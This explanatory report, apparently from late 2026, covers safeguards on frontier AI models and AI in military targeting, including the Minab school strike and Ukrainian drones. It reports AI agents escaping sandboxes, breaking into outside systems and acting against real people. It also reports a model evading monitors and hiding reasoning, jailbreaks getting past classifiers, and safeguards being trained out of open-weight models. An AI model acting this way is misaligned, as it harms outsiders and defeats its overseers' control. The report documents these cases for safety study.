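# Safeguards in advanced AI and keeping AI out of military weapons: what is proposed and what could work

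## Where does AI enter a weapon, and what are the safeguards for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe if a very capable general system is misused or malfunctions, or if AI is used in war. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed different measures for these two risks. Safeguards apply to advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. For example, developers train a system to refuse dangerous requests or let outsiders test it before release. Limits on weapons would keep AI from selecting and attacking targets, or would require a person to make that decision. States have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2014, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

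An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a question into an answer. It is stored as a large set of numbers called weights. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's involvement. Many of the models in weapons are much narrower. For example, a model that recognises trucks in drone video can do little else.

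### The dangers

Safeguards on frontier models aim mainly at misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the danger that someone with harmful aims gets help from an AI model in making a weapon of mass destruction, such as a pathogen or a nerve agent. The main worry is that people without the training might be able to make such a weapon if a model can explain laboratory procedures and work out why an attempt failed. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. An AI system that acts on its own for long periods might pursue ends its developers never intended, and people might be unable to correct or stop it.

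Limits on AI in weapons are meant to prevent targeting errors and escalation. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that weapons built on modern AI fail in ways that older automated weapons do not. A model's accuracy can drop sharply when conditions differ from those in its training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Commanders may not foresee the failure because nobody can fully inspect how the model arrives at its output.

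Simmons-Edler and colleagues illustrate the risk of escalation with a hypothetical armed system patrolling a tense border. It classifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. If the other side also has automated forces, they may fire back, and the exchange could grow faster than either government can find out how it began. The researchers also think AI weapons can destabilise relations before anyone deploys them, because governments unsure how much a rival's AI will matter tend to spend heavily rather than risk falling behind.

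The two groups of dangers involve some of the same technology. Claude, a frontier model that Anthropic developed for general use, has also run inside the US military's main targeting software.

### The steps of an attack

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states disagree about how to word the legal definition. With a remotely operated weapon, a person chooses each target and orders the attack from a distance. Much of the AI now in military use fits neither description because it does only part of the work of selecting and attacking targets.

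The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an attack passes through the system.

AI enters first in the analysis of sensor data, because satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals produce far more than people can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. By 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding data from 179 sources into Maven, the Pentagon's AI system.

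The next step is nomination, when something in the data becomes a proposed target. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. This method suits moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from an older method, a database of known locations. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains this database of thousands of locations, gives each a number, and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. Software can draw on both methods. Before the Iran war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

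People then vet and approve the target. In US practice, legal advisers review it and a senior commander, usually of three-star rank, signs off. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop one. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person has the time or information to judge well. Many diplomats and campaigners therefore prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which a person must understand and effectively direct each use of force. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that operators of the current systems have very little time to review what the software shows them.

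After approval, Maven ranks the aircraft, ships and missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one and sends the order from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital officer said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine separate systems. Language models such as Claude let users ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The total gain in speed is hard to establish. An anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold gain and language models with a further fivefold gain. An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

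Then someone launches a munition, the part of a weapon that is fired, dropped or flown into a target, such as a missile, a shell or a one-way attack drone. Some munitions have terminal guidance, onboard software that steers them to the target in the last stretch of flight, even without a radio link. Afterwards, sensors record the damage and AI tools help assess it. Depending on the result, the same site may go back on the target list.

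Nothing in this sequence requires AI in the munition. A cruise missile that flies to a set of coordinates will hit whatever is there, whether the coordinates came from an analyst with a paper map or a computer model. An inspector could take the missile apart and find no AI, even if AI had shaped every step before launch. It is also common for a soldier to pick out a truck by eye and for an AI model on board a drone to fly it into the truck. So a rule about what a munition contains and a rule about who chose the target would each miss much of what the other would cover.

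The Iran war shows how much AI can do before a weapon is launched. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS considers possible without it. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven was used to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

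### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that between 157 and 168 people died, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher figures.

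Many people soon blamed AI, usually claiming that a targeting system worked from stale data and picked out a school. The part about stale data comes from the preliminary findings of an internal US military inquiry, which The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, citing people whom investigators had briefed. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry still labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command, and officers there used that entry to create the strike coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against recent imagery, and the inquiry had not yet established why nobody did. Two sources who spoke to Reuters (2026) also pointed to outdated data.

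The part about AI has much weaker support. Investigators examined whether an AI model or another data-processing program was to blame, and officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that ordinary human error was the probable cause. Reporters separately established that Maven helped draw up and rank targets for the campaign as a whole, but no public document shows whether it proposed the school, passed along an old database entry, or played no part. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that question, Air Force Times reported.

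In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officers told him the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have caught the mistake. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues instead that bad data in a target-selection system probably led to the strike, and that AI spreads such errors faster and further.

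Both accounts are consistent with the entry being out of date. They differ on whether the pace that AI made possible left too little time to check it. There is some evidence that it did, since three people who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

Later reporting focused on the approval step. In July three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays this account and cites one source as saying that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database. A US official told the Associated Press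 that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the discovery was not shared widely enough between agencies. If these sources are right, an analyst and a surveillance tool had both detected the problem, and the organisation lost or overrode the information.

By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. O'Connor lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as the reported causes, but names no official who backs the claim about AI. President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us."

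Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. This duty under international humanitarian law, the law of war, requires forces to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever tools they use. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered this strike, because the missile was a Tomahawk that flew to coordinates officers had prepared. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine gave it.

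### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI is used mainly at the end of an attack, to guide a drone to its target. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers a small explosive craft by watching video from its camera, and radio jamming can cut the connection before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without that connection. Once the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks the software onto it, the software follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows this in a video feed that Russian forces intercepted, in which the drone locks on, loses its signal and carries on to the target.

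Ukrainian companies sell such functions as separate software that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Breaking Defense (2025) summarised a think-tank study reporting that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on footage from the front and raised a drone's odds of hitting its target three- or four-fold. Safeguards at frontier AI companies would do little to prevent this, because the developers did not need a frontier model.

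The best-known use of AI targeting came on 1 June 2025, when 117 Ukrainian drones attacked airbases deep inside Russia. Project Ploughshares notes that people chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack despite jamming. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

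A drone that only follows the target its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person made the selection. Newer systems do more of the selecting. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report on AI at the front, a Ukrainian is quoted as saying that the software detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it when the pilot may not see it at all. If the pilot still has to confirm the target, a human remains in the loop but is judging the software's suggestion. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones whose onboard computer takes over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyses live video to identify military equipment. Removing the confirmation step from systems like these might require only a software change, with no change to the camera, processor or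 airframe.

### Reports of weapons that choose their own targets

In a narrow sense, autonomous weapons are decades old. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, searches for radar emissions and dives at their source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat it as an early autonomous weapon, but a predictable one with simple tracking functions. The reports from 2026, which vary a good deal in quality, are about weapons that recognise vehicles, buildings or people by their appearance.

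The strongest physical evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. In the wreckage they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Nvidia does not sell the device in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

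Readable code is better evidence than a soldier's recollection or a manufacturer's brochure, but it still comes from one side in the war. It also doesn't prove that no operator intervened in a drone's last minute of flight, because it only shows what the drone was able to do.

One Ukrainian case rests on the account of a single drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut in which drones flew into a designated area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked them. Ukrainian forces later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the New Scientist article. Another summary, *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), says only that the drones "may" have killed people. No operator could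 watch what the drones did after contact was lost, and other weapons could have caused the damage. The date is also uncertain. Both summaries put the trial about two years before June 2026, but the first also places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

The Hornet has reportedly been used in far larger numbers. It is an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, made by the US company Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Janes's own reference work describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the drones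 "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front.

If that description is literally true, autonomous attacks had become routine by the summer of 2026. But "AI targeting" can equally mean that the software marks a truck and a person watching the video approves the attack, or that a person picks the truck and the software only follows it. The strike count is consistent with all three. Telling them apart requires knowing how crews set up the drones before launch and what, if anything, an operator did before each one dived.

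## What safeguards can be built into an AI model?

Developers can build safeguards into a model during training or put them around the model once it is in use. *Position* (2026), a paper that warns that censors could use the same tools, describes three layers of control on most frontier language models. Developers first choose the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They then tune the model to follow some instructions and decline others. Finally, they add controls that operate while the model runs. A closed model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, can have all three layers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the third layer and try to undo the second.

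### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a training text of hundreds of billions of tokens. If developers remove the documents on a subject before training, the model should learn little about it. They filter the data mainly to keep a model from learning what a novice would need to make a biological or chemical weapon.

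The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, scored the rest for risk and discarded those that scored too high. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, 8 to 9% of the total.

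The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, well above chance, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

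Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models did well too. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge, although the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

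The main drawback of filtering is that it removes knowledge that doctors and biologists would use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, at moderate cost, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gets both versions from a single training run by confining the dangerous knowledge to a set of weights that the developer can delete. But its largest model had only 254 million weights, and its experiments used Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

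Another objection, raised in *Position*, is that a developer who can remove knowledge of pathogens from a model can also remove whatever a government wants to hide from its citizens. Few have the money and expertise to retrain a large model on censored data, so this risk comes mostly from states and large companies.

### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Developers also have people or other models score the model's answers, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The trained model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent but still helps with chemistry homework.

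Refusal training deters casual misuse and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it also makes the model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

Its weakness is that the knowledge remains in the model. Jain and others (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, because making a weapon involves many steps and a novice would need help with nearly all of them. In one automated test at Anthropic, a model with no other protection refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts.

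### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can stop a dangerous answer when refusal training fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer token by token as the main model writes it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. If a new danger appears, staff can revise the rules and generate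 new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some testers extracted harmful information. One apparent success came from a fault in how engineers had installed the classifiers.

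The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a more permissive version. In the automated test, this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real user requests and took 23.7% more computation to run.

Later testers found ways past this generation too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign with an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, since some answers look innocent on their own. This worked better but took 50% more computing power to run. The researchers then put a less demanding classifier in front, which checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final version, this front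 stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done those calculations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Serious bypasses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
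| Old design: separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious bypass is an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. All three newer designs had fewer than half as many serious bypasses per attempt as the old one. The numbers are too small to show which of the three is the most robust, but the drop in computation is clear. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of requests. After a great deal of effort, experts working outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe.

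Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, had similar results. In December 2025 the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The extra time would discourage a casual user more than a determined group.

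### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Classifiers are harder to use in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Mythos-class models only to selected organisations, because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to trusted partners.

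Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier is triggered, the request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. A harmless question therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic knowingly set the classifiers to react to many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should be able to get Fable 5 to answer only the harmless requests within that margin.

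At least 95% of early sessions never switched to the weaker model, Opus, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). At launch, however, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus. Anthropic told Fortune that it expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working to block fewer.

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and it placed export controls on both models. The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass unlocked nothing unique to Fable 5, since weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises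 more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, though it says government testers judged both the old and new safeguards to be very strong. It also concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions

Monitoring is meant to catch harm that no user asked for. Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, browsing the internet and using other tools. An agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. If a step looks suspicious, the monitor blocks it or alerts a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability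 as how well people can tell, from such evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

A monitor only helps if it is running. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company believed its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had it running at the time. This is OpenAI's estimate of how well its own tool would have worked.

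Ordinary computer security can also catch a misbehaving agent. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI also used an AI monitor to look for cheating across its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the monitor's counts as a minimum because some cases may be missed.

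Monitoring takes computing power and staff time. More seriously, it may be becoming less reliable. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight might weaken. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the work, and *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures.

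One experiment gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model that AISI tested managed only problems that would take six minutes. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the less its chain of thought reveals to a monitor. Researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

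In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Anthropic had also supplied a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that monitoring still works best against harm that takes many steps.

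Models sometimes behave differently when they appear to be observed, which makes tests of their behavior harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor.

The decline seems tied to what makes models more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI, found that the better a model predicts text, the better it reasons without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they get more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign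 that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Shutting a system down

An alarm helps only if someone can stop the system. An operator can end an agent's task, cut its internet connection or cancel the passwords it uses. The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it from everyone at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, because the US export controls barred foreign nationals from using them and the company had no quick way to check users' nationality. It did not fully restore Fable 5 until 1 July, so customers who had done nothing wrong lost access for almost three weeks.

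That case shows that a company can quickly switch off a closed model when a government orders it to. It provides little evidence about whether people could stop an AI system that was working against them, because neither model was doing so.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests after agents in a cybersecurity test used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI also restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring, and it was ready to resume most testing by the end of September. The pause came only after the agents had acted. Shutdown also fails if a copy of the model is running on a computer the developer doesn't control.

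### Making open-weight models harder to retrain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or force anyone to run a classifier or a monitor. Any protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive further training by people who want to remove it.

Most protections do not last long. O'Brien and colleagues report that users could undo earlier methods within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Some protections wear off even when nobody is trying to remove them. The team tested circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas filtering the training data remained as effective as before.

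The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on the kind of text that the filter had removed. They held up through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other methods could withstand. Adding circuit breaking helped against some attacks, but no combination that the team tried stopped all of them.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be harder to get than computing power, because the dataset and tests they used had cost their makers more than $200,000. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites the case of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers had left certain viral genomes out of the training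 data, and other researchers regained some of the missing abilities by retraining the model on them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. Their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens to reach that level with filtering alone, and 2.1 million with the extra steps. General performance barely changed, though the model got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest related subject.

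The advantage grew with model size, from three times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. If that trend continued, the method could matter a good deal for frontier models, which are far larger. But 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as a shelf of novels, and retraining a small model on it takes little computing power.

Open-weight models also limit what the safeguards on closed ones can achieve. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A refusal by a closed model may therefore delay a hacker by only a few months, unless the open model that follows has lasting safeguards.

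### Why these safeguards do little about weapons

A safeguard works only while whoever runs the model leaves it in place. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and decides which customers get the version with fewer restrictions. A company can keep safeguards on a model while it stays on the company's servers, though the Pentagon objects to suppliers setting such limits. An army that has a model's weights can remove the classifiers and monitors and retrain the model to stop refusing.

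Narrow targeting software, such as a program that finds trucks in drone video, receives no requests in words that it could refuse and writes no reasoning that a monitor could read. Filtering its training data would mean leaving out the trucks, but developers can supply their own footage, as Ukrainian developers did when they retrained public models. A manufacturer could limit a drone to a set area or require its pilot's confirmation, but a military that controls the software could delete either rule.

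## What outside checks on AI developers are proposed?

Outside checks on developers are meant to stop a company from weakening its safeguards when those safeguards cost money or slow its work. The proposals range from promises nobody can enforce to a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI work everywhere, but only the milder checks exist so far.

| Check | Who checks | Power over the developer | Status in December 2026 |
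|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company's own staff, its board and an auditor it hires | None in law | Six US companies have signed |
| Evaluators inside companies | Independent research groups | They can publish findings, with some redactions | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government testing before release | US and UK officials | None directly, though the US has used export controls | Exists, by agreement with developers |
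| Market regulation | European Commission | Can test models, restrict sales and impose fines | In force |
| Legal power to block training | A national regulator | Could stop a training run | Proposed |
| International halt | Inspectors under a treaty | Could close unregistered data centres, with sanctions or force behind them | Draft text only |
| Threatened sabotage | Rival states' spies | Cyberattacks or military strikes | A theory, which its authors think already describes reality |

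### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

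- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the model to get into other computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

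The part about computer systems followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider had examined any of its models.

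Critics object that the companies are checking themselves. Each one picks and pays its auditor, and breaking the Accord carries no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Trump told reporters that AI firms should do so, though he called the Accord morally binding. In its favour, the companies could agree to it far faster than Congress could pass a law, and the text leaves open writing the measures into law later. Because the deadlines are public, journalists and investors can also see who has missed one. But if the audits stay private, the public will learn only that a company hired an auditor, not what the auditor found.

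### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for long periods and can look around for themselves, whereas a visiting auditor depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

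OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each group examines an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

METR's first results show both the value of this access and its limits. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Outsiders with only the published report would have struggled to correct that understatement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could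 help other developers speed up, so readers can see little of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, since examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. An evaluator who could lose access might hesitate to publish something damaging. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to solve this by requiring every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. That would protect their access, but they could still only warn people about a dangerous model, and it would take a regulator to stop it.

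### Government testing before release

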